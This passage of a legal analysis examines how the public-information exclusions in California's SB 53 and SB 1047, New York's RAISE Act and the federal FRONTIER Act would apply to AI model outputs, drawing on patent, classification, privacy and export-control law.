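SB 1047 would probably have excluded only the information in the textbook, while SB 53 probably excludes the information in both sources. Neither text requires anyone to calculate the model's contribution this way, but both exclusions have the same effect as assuming the man had already read the public sources, and SB 53's exclusion covers more of them.

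### What each law subtracts

SB 1047's exclusion applied only if the information was "reasonably" accessible to "an ordinary person". SB 53 drops both qualifications, which helps developers, but it also requires the public version to be "in a substantially similar form". In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the public source could be anything except "a covered model or covered model derivative", so a smaller AI model could count. SB 53 excludes all foundation models as sources, whatever their size.

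SB 1047's clause had a drafting fault. It excluded harms "caused or materially enabled by" public information, but every attack depends on some public facts, such as a street map. Read literally, the clause could have exempted an attack even if the model also supplied a vital secret. A court would surely have limited it to harms that public facts alone could account for. SB 53 excludes a risk "from" public information, which makes it easier to exclude only the risk that public facts create. That risk is still hard to separate from the risk the secret creates when the secret is useless without the public facts.

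The exclusion was a late addition to SB 53. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. The committee paraphrased it as covering information in "substantially the same form as a publicly available source". "The same" is stricter than the enacted "similar", so the paraphrase gives some support to a narrow reading of the exclusion.

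New York's RAISE Act had no such exclusion when the legislature first passed it. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) quotes the definition of critical harm, which doesn't mention public information, and neither does the definition in the earlier print on the New York State Senate's website. A developer could still have argued that its model was not a "substantial factor" because the attacker could have used a library. But it would have had to show that the library would have helped the attacker as much as the model did, whereas under an exclusion it only has to show that the information was publicly accessible.

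The chapter amendment on the New York State Senate's website added California's exclusion word for word, giving developers an exception they had not had before. The same amendment also loosened the test for the model's contribution.

### Paywalls, libraries, leaks and translations

Neither California text defines "publicly accessible". Export-control law has detailed rules on what counts as "published", but the closest body of court decisions on public access is in patent law, because nobody can patent an invention that a publicly accessible document already describes. The test is whether people who know the subject could find the document with reasonable diligence. In *In re Hall* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a single doctoral thesis in the library of Freiburg University in Germany was publicly accessible because the library had catalogued it. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), the same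 court reached the opposite result for undergraduate theses at Reed College, which were indexed only by the students' names.

If a California court borrowed patent law's test, SB 53's exclusion would cover almost anything a diligent specialist could find. The test isn't an obvious fit, because patent law uses a skilled searcher to decide what is new to a field, while a safety law is meant to protect against attackers who may have no skill. The table gives the most likely results under each text when a model outputs information that also exists in one other place.

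| Where else the information exists | Does the risk count under SB 1047? | Does it count under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A journal article that anyone can buy for $40 | Probably not | Probably not |
| A catalogued report in one library that admits visitors | Arguable | Probably not |
| An archive that admits only approved researchers | Yes | Yes |
| A stolen file on an open website | Probably not, if it is easy to find | Probably not |
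| An article in a small Hungarian journal | Arguable | Arguable |
| A web page that a small foundation model wrote | Probably not | Probably |

The price of a journal article shouldn't matter much, since shops are open to the public even though they charge for their goods. It matters more whether the seller will deal with anyone who pays. A technical database sold only to universities and companies, at $20,000 a year, is closer to a closed archive than to a $40 article. A report in a library 3,000 miles away is open to the public, but an ordinary person might not "reasonably" be able to get to it, and only SB 1047 uses that word.

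Neither exclusion requires the public source to be lawful. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California trade-secret case, a state appeals court declined to uphold an order against posting a program that unscrambled DVDs, partly because the program had spread so widely that its contents were probably no longer secret. By the same reasoning, a stolen weapons file that anyone can download is publicly accessible, while one that circulates in an invitation-only chat group is not. This result is uncomfortable because a single upload of stolen material could remove a risk from every developer's assessment.

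The word "form" is hard to apply to foreign-language sources. A Hungarian article and a plain English explanation may have the same content, but someone who can't read Hungarian would hardly call them similar. A developer would answer that readers can use free translation software, but the strength of that answer may depend on the software. SB 53's definition of a foundation model covers a chatbot that translates but not a program that only translates, because such a program is not "designed for generality of output". A developer that relied on the chatbot would therefore be using one foundation model to excuse another.

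The exclusion is hardest to apply to web pages that an AI wrote. A court would do better to look at where the information on the page originated. Otherwise, a developer could argue that anything on a website comes from "a source other than a foundation model", because a website is not itself a model. A user could then paste a model's dangerous answer onto a forum, and the same answer would no longer count against the model. Looking at origin protects the purpose of the clause, but it is difficult because most web pages don't record who or what wrote them. It also needs a limit. If a chemist uses a model to draft a paper, checks every claim in the laboratory and publishes it under her name, the paper is surely a human source.

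### Why another model is not a public source

SB 53's findings don't explain why the law excludes foundation models as sources of publicly accessible information, but the committee's reliance on "marginal risk" suggests a reason. If the aim is to measure the risk AI models add beyond that of older technologies such as search engines, the baseline can't include other AI models.

The rule also prevents the baseline from rising with every release. If ten companies released models one after another, and each model raised a group's chance of a successful attack by half a percentage point over the previous one, the group's chance could go from 1 to 6 per cent. If earlier models counted as public sources, each company could truthfully say that it had added only half a point, and perhaps none would have a material risk to report. Two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same week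 could each cite the other's model as a public source.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, would make this worse. Their developers cannot recall the copies, so a single careless release would permanently add everything the model can explain to the baseline of publicly accessible information. SB 1047 partly allowed this by counting smaller models as public sources, so its exclusion would have grown as those models improved.

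There is still a serious argument for counting open models in the baseline. A true counterfactual baseline would include every tool an attacker could use. If he can already download the help he wants, the same help from a new model doesn't improve his chances, and keeping it out of that model protects nobody. This argument was strong against SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market. It is weaker against SB 53, which mainly requires developers to assess and disclose the risk, because officials would probably want to know that a new model can help an attacker even if other models already can.

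A developer might still rely on the word "materially" to argue that its model's contribution was immaterial because the attacker would otherwise have used an open model. A court that applied the but-for test would have to take this argument seriously, but one that read the definition as a whole probably would not, because the argument would leave SB 53's rule on foundation models with almost no effect.

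The rule has a gap for AI tools that aren't foundation models. The drug-design system that researchers altered to propose toxic molecules was a specialised tool, so it probably isn't a foundation model under AGORA's text of SB 53. If someone put such a tool online for anyone to use, a frontier model that produced the same molecules could arguably qualify for the exclusion, even though the tool is also AI.

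### When the information has to be public

SB 53 doesn't specify the date by which information must be publicly accessible for the exclusion to apply. Suppose a company releases a model in March, and in April the model gives a user a procedure that is in no public source. A journal publishes the procedure in June, and the user carries out an attack in September. If accessibility is judged on the date of the attack, the exclusion applies, even though the procedure wasn't public when the model provided it.

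The wording suggests that the information must be accessible on the date of the model's answer. The exclusion covers information that a model "outputs" if the information "is" otherwise accessible, and both verbs are in the present tense. On that reading, the journal article was published too late to help the company.

This works less well for an assessment before release, when the model has given no answers to the public. The developer can only check what is accessible at that time, and that may change. A website may disappear, leaving the model as the only source of what was on it. Users may also post the model's answers online, and within a year nobody may be able to tell which pages existed before those answers.

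Patent law avoids these problems with a fixed date, usually tied to the day the inventor applied. SB 53 could similarly compare each model with what was public on the day before its release, so that the model's own output wouldn't count as public information. Because websites can disappear, developers would also have to check from time to time whether the information was still public. SB 53 already requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but it doesn't require them to reassess models they have already released.

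### Information, coaching and action

SB 53's weapons clause covers "assistance", while the exclusion covers only "information that a frontier model outputs". Elsewhere, the law describes outputs more broadly, defining an AI model as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". Since the legislature didn't use that broader wording in the exclusion, it presumably meant to exempt only some of what models do.

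Coaching may fall outside the exclusion even if "information" includes every sentence a model produces. In the washing-machine story, the manual shows where the filter is, so a chatbot that repeats this adds no information. But if the owner sends a photograph and the chatbot replies that he has taken off the wrong panel, no manual contains that reply, because it is about what he has just done to his own machine. The same is true when an attacker describes a failed attempt and the model identifies his mistake.

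A developer would reply that published troubleshooting guides list the common mistakes, so the model's diagnosis exists in a "substantially similar form". That is persuasive if a symptom has one obvious cause. If it has a dozen possible causes and the model picks the right one from the guide's list, the model has contributed that choice. A related problem arises when a model pieces together facts from many public papers, because the combination may not be public even if each fact is.

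The exclusion fits actions even less well. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with software or machines. If an agent orders supplies or operates laboratory equipment, it helps by doing work. The public has no access to anything similar, because someone still has to carry out a published procedure. This is true even though an engineer might call the agent's commands "information".

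On this reading, the exclusion mattered most for early chatbots, which mainly answered questions, and will matter less as people hand whole tasks to agents. A developer relying on the exclusion would also need evidence that the danger comes from the facts rather than from the model's help in using them, and a list of books containing those facts would not be enough.

### Whether the exclusion excuses too much

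One argument for the exclusion is based on free speech. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper printed a rape victim's name, which the sheriff's department had left in its press room by mistake. The Supreme Court overturned an award of damages against the paper, partly because punishing people for repeating publicly available information does little to keep it private. A law that penalised a company whenever its model repeated information from a library book would face the same criticism. SB 53 needs the exclusion less than SB 1047 did, because it doesn't penalise a company for what its model says.

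Supporters can also argue that the exclusion treats developers and search engines consistently. A search engine that leads a user to a dangerous page has no duties under these laws, so it seems unfair to impose duties on a developer whose model repeats the page. This argument holds if the model only repeats the page. But a model can also identify which of many pages is correct and explain its jargon, which a search engine leaves to the user. If the model explains the jargon, a court could find that its output is not in a "substantially similar form" to the public page. The phrase is less useful when the model picks out the correct page, because that page was already public.

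The main argument against the exclusion is that people often wouldn't have found the public information themselves. The man in the first example gained four percentage points from the model, but only one of them might count under SB 53. The exclusion leaves out the most when an attacker is impatient or bad at research, because he gains the most from a model that saves him the search. A defender of the exclusion could answer that the developer didn't make the facts public and can't know which customers are lazy. That is a good reason not to hold the developer liable for an attack, but it does little to justify leaving the danger out of a safety assessment.

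The exclusion also gives developers a reason to welcome the publication of dangerous material, since every new public source reduces what they have to assess. Companies seem unlikely to publish weapons information for this purpose, but researchers who test models might quote the models' answers in their papers, and a developer could then cite those papers as public sources.

Outsiders can't easily check how developers use the exclusion. SB 53 requires transparency reports to summarise assessments of catastrophic risks, and an excluded risk doesn't meet the law's definition of one. A company could conclude that all of its model's output about a pathogen is already published and leave the subject out of its report. A modest amendment would require large developers to list the risks they exclude for this reason. A public list might direct attackers to the sources, but developers could send the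 list confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services.

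## Scattered public information that a model puts together

Every fact in a model's answer may be public even if no public document combines them as the answer does. The facts may be spread across different journals, some may contradict one another, and no author may have explained which to use first. A model can choose among them, correct the mistakes and put the rest in order. SB 53 excludes the risk from such an answer only if the information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". The law doesn't specify whether this test applies to the separate facts or the finished answer.

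Summaries of the law can hide the problem by shortening its wording. Goodwin refers only to risks from "publicly accessible information", which could excuse any answer built from public facts. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) keeps "substantially similar form" but shortens the rest to "another source". Under that wording, one chatbot's synthesis would be excused if another chatbot had produced a similar one.

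### Forty sources and one plan

Suppose a user asks a model for a plan to make a weapon, and the model combines forty public sources that each supply one step. Four of the sources contain errors, and none explains the order of the steps. The model corrects the errors and puts the steps in order, which produces a plan unlike anything published.

A court could apply the exclusion fact by fact, looking for each of the plan's forty steps in public sources. Thirty-six steps match a source directly, and the four corrected steps match if the correct version is public somewhere else. But the order of the steps is also information, and no source contains it. So even on this reading, the developer can exclude the whole plan only if the order counts as presentation rather than information.

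The alternative is to compare the whole plan with the closest public source. Each source covers one of the plan's forty steps, so none is substantially similar to the plan, and the exclusion doesn't apply. The table shows the result under each reading for this plan and three variations.

| What the model produces | Comparing fact by fact | Comparing the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The forty facts in alphabetical order, errors included | Excluded | Arguable: no single source has the list, but the model has added little |
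| The corrected plan, in order | Excluded, except perhaps the order and any correction that is not public | Not excluded |
| The same plan, when a published review article already sets it out | Excluded | Excluded |
| The same plan, when the review article covers 35 of the 40 steps | Excluded, except perhaps the order of the other five steps and any correction that is not public | Depends on how hard the missing steps are |

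The wording of the exclusion in AGORA's copy of SB 53 somewhat supports comparing the model's output as a whole. "Form" more naturally describes how someone has arranged and explained facts than the separate facts themselves. The text also refers to "a source", in the singular, but this is weak evidence because California's Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53, has a general rule that the singular includes the plural. A developer could also argue that the exclusion covers "information", which can come in small pieces.

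The law's purpose is a better guide. If legislators wanted to measure what models add beyond search engines, they had to count the work of combining sources, because a search engine returns forty links and leaves that work to the user. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a single mistake ruins the plan and that the steps are independent. A man working alone has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right. With the forty uncombined sources, his chance rises to 97 per cent, and with the model's plan it is 99 per cent.

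*working alone: 0.95^40 ≈ 13 per cent*

*with the pile of sources: 0.97^40 ≈ 30 per cent*

*with the model's plan: 0.99^40 ≈ 67 per cent*

The model raises the chance of success by only two percentage points at each step, but by 37 points over the whole plan. The true gap would probably be smaller, because real steps are not independent and people can recover from some mistakes, but a comparison of single facts would not show the gap at all.

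The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the biosecurity danger in similar terms. It considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, and describes models that help people search the literature, reason through protocols and troubleshoot, partly replacing know-how that used to take decades of experience. The nearest legal writing, Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), is about intelligence agencies. *The Collection Fallacy* argues that the rules on how those agencies collect and share information are based on the assumption that it moves in "discrete, traceable units", which no longer holds for AI models. The fact-by-fact reading of SB 53 depends on a similar assumption, because someone has to divide an answer into units before checking whether each one is public.

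### Classification by compilation

Governments have faced this problem with their own secrets. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the rules for classifying national security information, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy and that the individual items don't reveal. NASA's version, *14 CFR 1203.302* (2013), defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing" items. The forty-step plan is more than an aggregate of pre-existing items, since its order and possibly its corrections are new.

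Officials who buy AI systems have already heard this concern. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that an audience member asked Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, about language models that combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal classified information. Lugo said the question was popular.

Classification experts have long disagreed about whether to classify compilations of unclassified information. Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* against classifying a compilation to which the compiler has added nothing of substance. He reasoned that if such a compilation is secret, at least one item in it should have been secret from the start. He also counted the damage from releasing each unclassified item as zero, so the total for any number of items is also zero.

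That sum is right only if harms add up one by one, and in the forty-step example they don't. Quist's argument also depends on his view that officials should assume anyone receiving a document is highly qualified and already knows the related unclassified literature. Such a reader gains little from a compilation, but an attacker without training might gain a great deal.

Quist accepted that a compilation can deserve classification if an expert has added something substantial, such as by selecting the reliable data from a larger mass. His example was the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*. He rejected a separate rule for compilations that take great effort but no expertise. Under this test, the alphabetical list of forty facts is still public information, but the corrected plan is new. This seems a sensible way to read "substantially similar form", although there is more reason to count saved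 effort in a safety law than in classification.

Quist discusses *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), in which a court let the government withhold a list that included the unclassified titles of policy memoranda. He thought the order of the list may have been a major factor, because the court left open a later request for the titles in "scrambled" sequence. The case suggests that the order of a list can itself be information.

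In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial judge ordered the ratings released, partly because different people could have requested them one unit at a time, but an appeals court reversed the order. A chatbot user could similarly ask forty separate questions and merge the answers himself. Each answer might closely resemble a public page, so the exclusion would cover it even on the whole-answer reading, unless the developer assessed the conversations together.

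Section 1.7(e) can't apply directly to most of what a private model produces, because the order covers information about weapons of mass destruction only if the government owns, produces, commissions or controls it, and only designated officials can classify it. The order protects state secrets by restricting the people who handle them, whereas SB 53 doesn't make anything secret. A court could still borrow the order's test of whether a compilation reveals something its parts don't, because that test doesn't depend on who owns the information.

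The government once tried to use similar reasoning against a private publisher. In 1979 it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had no access to classified documents. Government lawyers argued, among other things, that public information can become dangerous enough to suppress when someone combines it. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, but he also found that the article contained vital concepts that weren't public, so the ruling doesn't establish that combining public information is enough to justify suppression. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. It had relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts nuclear weapons data, and Congress has passed no equivalent for chemical or biological weapons.

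### The mosaic in *CIA v. Sims*

In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA secretly paid for research into controlling human behaviour, under the name MKULTRA. Two members of the public later requested the names of the researchers and their institutions under the Freedom of Information Act. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names as "intelligence sources". It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, because a knowledgeable observer could often work out from them who had done the research. Under this argument, which lawyers call mosaic reasoning, the agency could withhold "superficially innocuous information" if it might help someone identify a source.

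The mosaic theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in CIA v. Sims, protects a secret by withholding harmless pieces of it. If a court applied that reasoning to SB 53, every public fact in a model's answer might count as dangerous because an attacker could combine it with others, and the law's exclusion for publicly available information would have almost no effect. The Court in Sims also relied on a statute that told the Director of Central Intelligence to protect sources, and it deferred to the Director because he knew "the whole picture". A company deciding what to put in its own safety assessment has a much weaker claim to deference.

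Another part of the opinion fits AI models better. The Court noted that revealing the CIA's subscription to an obscure public journal from Eastern Europe could help an adversary, because it would show what interested the agency. Knowing which public source was chosen can therefore be valuable. When a model picks forty useful papers out of many thousands, the user learns which ones matter, even if he then reads the papers himself.

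### Practical obscurity

The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to addressing the forty-source problem in a privacy case, *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A journalist and a press group had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet", or criminal record summary, of Charles Medico. They argued that he had little privacy left to protect because the events on a rap sheet were already public. The Court rejected this argument. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It treated the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records as worth protecting.

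The Court added that nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act to get such summaries if they were freely available. Similarly, a user who could easily find the plan elsewhere would have less reason to ask a model for it.

But the rule in *Reporters Committee* protects the person described in the records and limits what the government must release. In a footnote, the Court distinguished this question from whether someone can sue for invasion of privacy and whether the Constitution protects the information. A newspaper that had visited the courthouses and built its own summary would have been in a different legal position from the FBI, and an AI developer is more like the newspaper. The case is therefore no authority for stopping a developer from compiling public facts. Its account of how compilation changes access is still good evidence of what "publicly accessible in a substantially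 similar form" could mean, especially in a law that mainly requires developers to assess and disclose.

### A synthesis under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion for public "information" as SB 53, but it limits its weapons clause to "assistance that is not publicly available". A synthesis can satisfy that clause and still fall within the exclusion. No public source merges and corrects the forty sources, so the assistance isn't publicly available. But if a court applied the exclusion to each fact separately and treated their order as presentation, it would find all the information public. The synthesis would then be excluded, because the exclusion overrides the rest of the definition.

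A developer could defend this result on the ground that exclusions exist to remove things a main clause would otherwise include. If the whole answer were compared both times, the exclusion would remove little in weapons cases. But the bill is probably better read as covering the synthesis, because merging and correcting sources, like coaching, is more than supplying information. The exclusion also applies only to a risk "from" public information, and in the arithmetic above the rise from 30 to 67 per cent comes from what the model did with the sources.

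The opposite mismatch is also possible. The weapons clause, unlike the exclusion, doesn't rule out other models as public sources, so it might not cover a plan that a rival company's chatbot already produces. Chatbots are good at synthesis, so this gap could matter often. Congress could close it by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause.

### Whether every useful answer is a synthesis

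Developers have a good objection to comparing whole answers. Almost everything useful that a model writes combines several sources. Even the chatbot in the washing-machine story might have combined a manual with a few forum posts. If combining sources always disqualified an answer from the exclusion, the exclusion would cover only near-copies, and a legislature that wanted that result would be unlikely to choose the word "similar".

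Supporters of the whole-answer reading can reply that "substantially" allows for ordinary rewriting. If two textbooks each explain a process and a model blends them, its answer is still close to either book. The forty-source plan is different because a reader of any one source would have almost none of the plan. They can also point to the rest of SB 53's definition. Whether the exclusion applies doesn't matter for a synthesis about washing machines, because it doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

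The second point is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion exists for answers that would otherwise meet the definition. A narrow definition therefore can't justify reading the exclusion so narrowly that it covers nothing. But for a court, reading the exclusion too broadly would be the worse mistake. That would let a developer leave out a complete weapons plan because each line of it appears in a library, whereas reading the exclusion too narrowly only adds to the developer's paperwork.

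It is harder to decide how much public information a model must put together before its answer counts as a contribution to harm. Quist mentions a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, and nobody could say how to treat a list of 23 or 499. The same problem arises with a review article that covers 35 of the 40 steps. Counting steps won't solve it, because the missing five might be trivial or the only hard ones. It would be better to ask whether someone with the best single public source could do roughly what someone with the model's answer could do. Testers could compare people using each before release, provided they chose people with the right level of skill.

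Basing the exclusion on the whole answer would also make a developer's claims easier to check, because the company would have to produce one document that an auditor could read beside the model's output. If the exclusion applied fact by fact, the company might instead hand the auditor forty documents and argue that together they amount to the plan.

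## How export-control law defines technology and the public domain

American export-control rules determine which know-how a company may send abroad freely, and they define several things that the AI statutes leave open. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, software and know-how, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms, including chemical and biological warfare agents. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 set the general policy that the government should classify research that had to be secret and leave other fundamental research unrestricted as far as the law allowed.

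### "Technology" and the part that is "required"

BIS's *Part 772* defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installation and repair. This information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula or a conversation. BIS also keeps a list of controlled items, many of which it identifies by their performance. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the rule that the controls apply to technology "required" for a listed item.

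"Required" technology is only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance level. BIS gives the example of a product that it controls at 400 MHz and above. A manufacturer using methods A, B and C can make the product run at 399 MHz at most, and adding D and E takes it past 400. Only D and E are required technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five methods.

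The phrase "peculiarly responsible" also appears in the definition of "specially designed" equipment, where a note describes it as "a direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special". The note gives the example of a garage door opener, which could signal an explosive charge but has too short a range and too simple an encoding to count as equipment specially designed for that purpose. This standard is much stricter than the most likely reading of SB 53's "materially contribute", which covers any contribution that is more than trivial.

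The 400 MHz example also assumes a customer who can already manage A, B and C. A person without training may need A as much as E. A model that taught him the first three methods could bring him to 399 MHz without giving him any required technology. BIS makes the assumption of skill explicit in another definition, "build-to-print technology", which covers production information that is enough for "an inherently capable end user" to make a product from drawings without further help. Assuming a skilled user suits rules aimed mainly at foreign governments and manufacturers better than it suits a law that also has to cover novices.

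### Published information and fundamental research

Technology falls outside the EAR if it is "published", which BIS's *Part 734* defines as made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This covers technology available in open libraries, at open conferences, on public websites or through a subscription that any individual can buy. A manuscript counts as published once its author sends it to a journal intending it to become public if accepted.

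These rules settle some of the cases that SB 53's exclusion for public information leaves unclear. A $40 journal article counts as published, and so does a report in a single library open to the public. A database that the seller offers only to universities and companies probably doesn't. Price used to matter more. A supplement in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) discussed databases that anyone could order by mail but that the seller had priced for specialists. The current text has no price condition. Unlike SB 53, it requires the technology to be unclassified, so a classified file leaked online doesn't become "published."

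With a few exceptions, the form of published information doesn't matter under the EAR. A printed book of encryption code is not subject to the regulations, but the same code on a disk can be. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, files for making a gun stay controlled even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool. A drawing of the same part on the same website would count as published. The difference seems to be how much work remains for the user, which also matters for AI agents.

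The exclusion for fundamental research covers results that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and are free to publish. According to BIS, once a researcher or company decides to keep results proprietary, the technology in them becomes subject to the EAR. If two laboratories make the same discovery, the one that plans to publish it can email it to a colleague in Norway, while the one that keeps it confidential may need a licence to do so. The exclusion protects open science, but it is a poor guide to which information is safe, because the discovery is equally dangerous in both cases.

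### The public domain in arms law and in Europe

ITAR uses the term "public domain", which covers much the same routes as the EAR, such as bookshops, libraries and patents, but has no entry for websites. Its general provision for public release applies only "after approval" by the relevant government agency. In 2013 the State Department used its authority over arms data to tell a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take down files for printing gun parts. ITAR also reserves its fundamental-research provision for universities, and Oklahoma State University warns in its guidance that a university loses the provision if it accepts restrictions on publication. Research at an AI company could therefore qualify as fundamental research under the EAR but not under ITAR.

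More than 40 countries coordinate their dual-use controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its General Technology Note applies the same "required" test and exempts technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. Copyrighted material can still count as public domain under this exemption. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 copies the note into its control list, which binds all member states.

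A Dutch case tested the exemptions under an earlier EU regulation. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, had produced a bird flu strain that could spread through the air between ferrets, and the government required an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and went to court. In 2013 a district court ruled that his work had a practical aim, so it wasn't basic scientific research. His use of known methods didn't put the paper in the public domain either, because he had made choices that led to new results. An appeals court set the decision aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it has little authority. But the district court's reasoning supports treating a model's synthesis of public sources as more than the sources themselves.

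### Weapons programmes and the "support" rule

Part 744 of the EAR adds controls that depend on what the recipient will do. Sections 744.2 to 744.4 require a licence for items that aren't on the list if the exporter knows they are for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. An older copy of section 744.2 in Chan Robles' *Title 15* defines knowledge to include "reason to know". These sections apply only to items "subject to the EAR", which published information is not, so an exporter doesn't need a licence under them to send a library book, even if they know the customer wants it for a weapon.

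Section 744.6 closes much of that gap by regulating people instead of items. It bars U.S. persons from "supporting" weapons work without a licence, and support includes performing any service they know may assist or benefit that work. BIS's definition of U.S. persons for this purpose includes citizens, companies organised under American law and anyone in the country. The service doesn't have to involve an item subject to the EAR, so an engineer who knowingly advises a foreign chemical weapons programme needs a licence even if every fact she uses comes from a textbook.

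ITAR has a similar rule for "defence services", meaning help given to foreign persons to design, produce or use arms. Section 124.1 requires approval even when all the information involved is in the public domain. The EU is more lenient. Article 8 of its regulation controls technical assistance related to listed items when the provider knows of a weapons use or the authorities have warned of one, but exempts assistance that "takes the form of transferring information" in the public domain. A provider who diagnoses a customer's mistake is arguably doing more than transferring information.

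The Department of Energy's rules in 10 CFR part 810 cover help with producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, outside the United States. Their definition of technology includes "assistance" in the form of instruction, training or consulting. They exempt transfers of publicly available information and technology, which leaves the same doubt about coaching as the EU rules do.

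| Rule | Coaching built only from public facts | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| EAR controls on listed technology | Not covered, unless the coaching adds unpublished technology | Transfer abroad or to a foreign person |
| EAR end-use rules (744.2 to 744.4) | The same | The exporter knows of the weapons use |
| EAR support rule (744.6) | Covered | A U.S. person knows that the service may assist the weapons work |
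| ITAR rule on defence services | Covered | The recipient is a foreign person and the help concerns listed arms |
| EU rule on technical assistance | Arguable | The help relates to a listed item, and the provider knows of the weapons use or has had a warning |
| 10 CFR part 810 | Arguable | The help concerns special nuclear material produced abroad |

### One model answer under the EAR

Suppose a user abroad asks an American company's model how to make a piece of equipment that BIS controls above a certain performance level. The model gives ten instructions. The first eight come from textbooks and produce equipment that performs just below that level. The last two raise its performance above the level. The ninth comes from a journal article, and the tenth corrects an error in that article and appears nowhere except in the model's answer.

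1. All ten instructions are "technology", because a manufacturer needs them to produce the equipment.
2. Only the ninth and tenth are "required".
3. The ninth is published, so it drops out. The tenth is not. It isn't fundamental research either, because the company is answering a customer and has no plan to publish.
4. Sending the tenth instruction abroad is an export, and whether it needs a licence depends on the list entry and the destination.
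5. If an employee learns that the equipment is for a chemical weapon, the end-use rules also apply to the tenth instruction, whatever the list entry, and the support rule applies to the whole service.

The user's location and nationality can change the result. Giving the fourth step to a foreign visitor in Ohio would be a "deemed export" to his home country. An American in Ohio could receive the tenth instruction without any export, because BIS excludes transfers between Americans inside the country.

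The fourth step is also open to doubt. Under the current text, a person "releases" technology by letting a foreigner inspect something or through "oral or written exchanges", with no mention of software that writes new technology on request. An older definition, in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), also covered applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience" acquired in the United States. That definition would have fit a model trained in the United States and used overseas better, though BIS wrote it with people in mind and has since dropped it.

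### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control the models themselves. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps them private. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, though BIS believed no existing model yet met the entry's criteria. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) noted that a Chinese company that trained such a model on chips subject to the EAR would have needed an American licence even to give it to another Chinese company in China.

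The entry excluded published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the published model that used the most. If someone had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the entry would have stopped covering every closed model trained with 4 × 10^26, even one that was better at chemistry. SB 53 avoids this moving baseline because it does not count other foundation models as public sources.

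Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS also warned that supplying advanced chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The weights entry stayed in the regulations until a new rule formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

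By then the Commerce Department had controlled two models without a list entry. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* links the letter to reports that researchers had bypassed safeguards on the models' cyberattack abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

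Mondaq calls it novel for the department to treat a model as an item subject to the EAR and access to it as an export. BIS had advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. The rule controls chips according to who will use them remotely, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

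### How useful the precedent is

A clear advantage of export law's lists is that a company can check whether its product is on them before shipping it. This works because a manufacturer exports the same drawing or machine many times. But a model writes a new answer for each user, so nobody can classify its answers in advance. Officials could list the model itself, as BIS did with 4E091, but an entry based on computing operations does not measure how much the model would help with a weapon.

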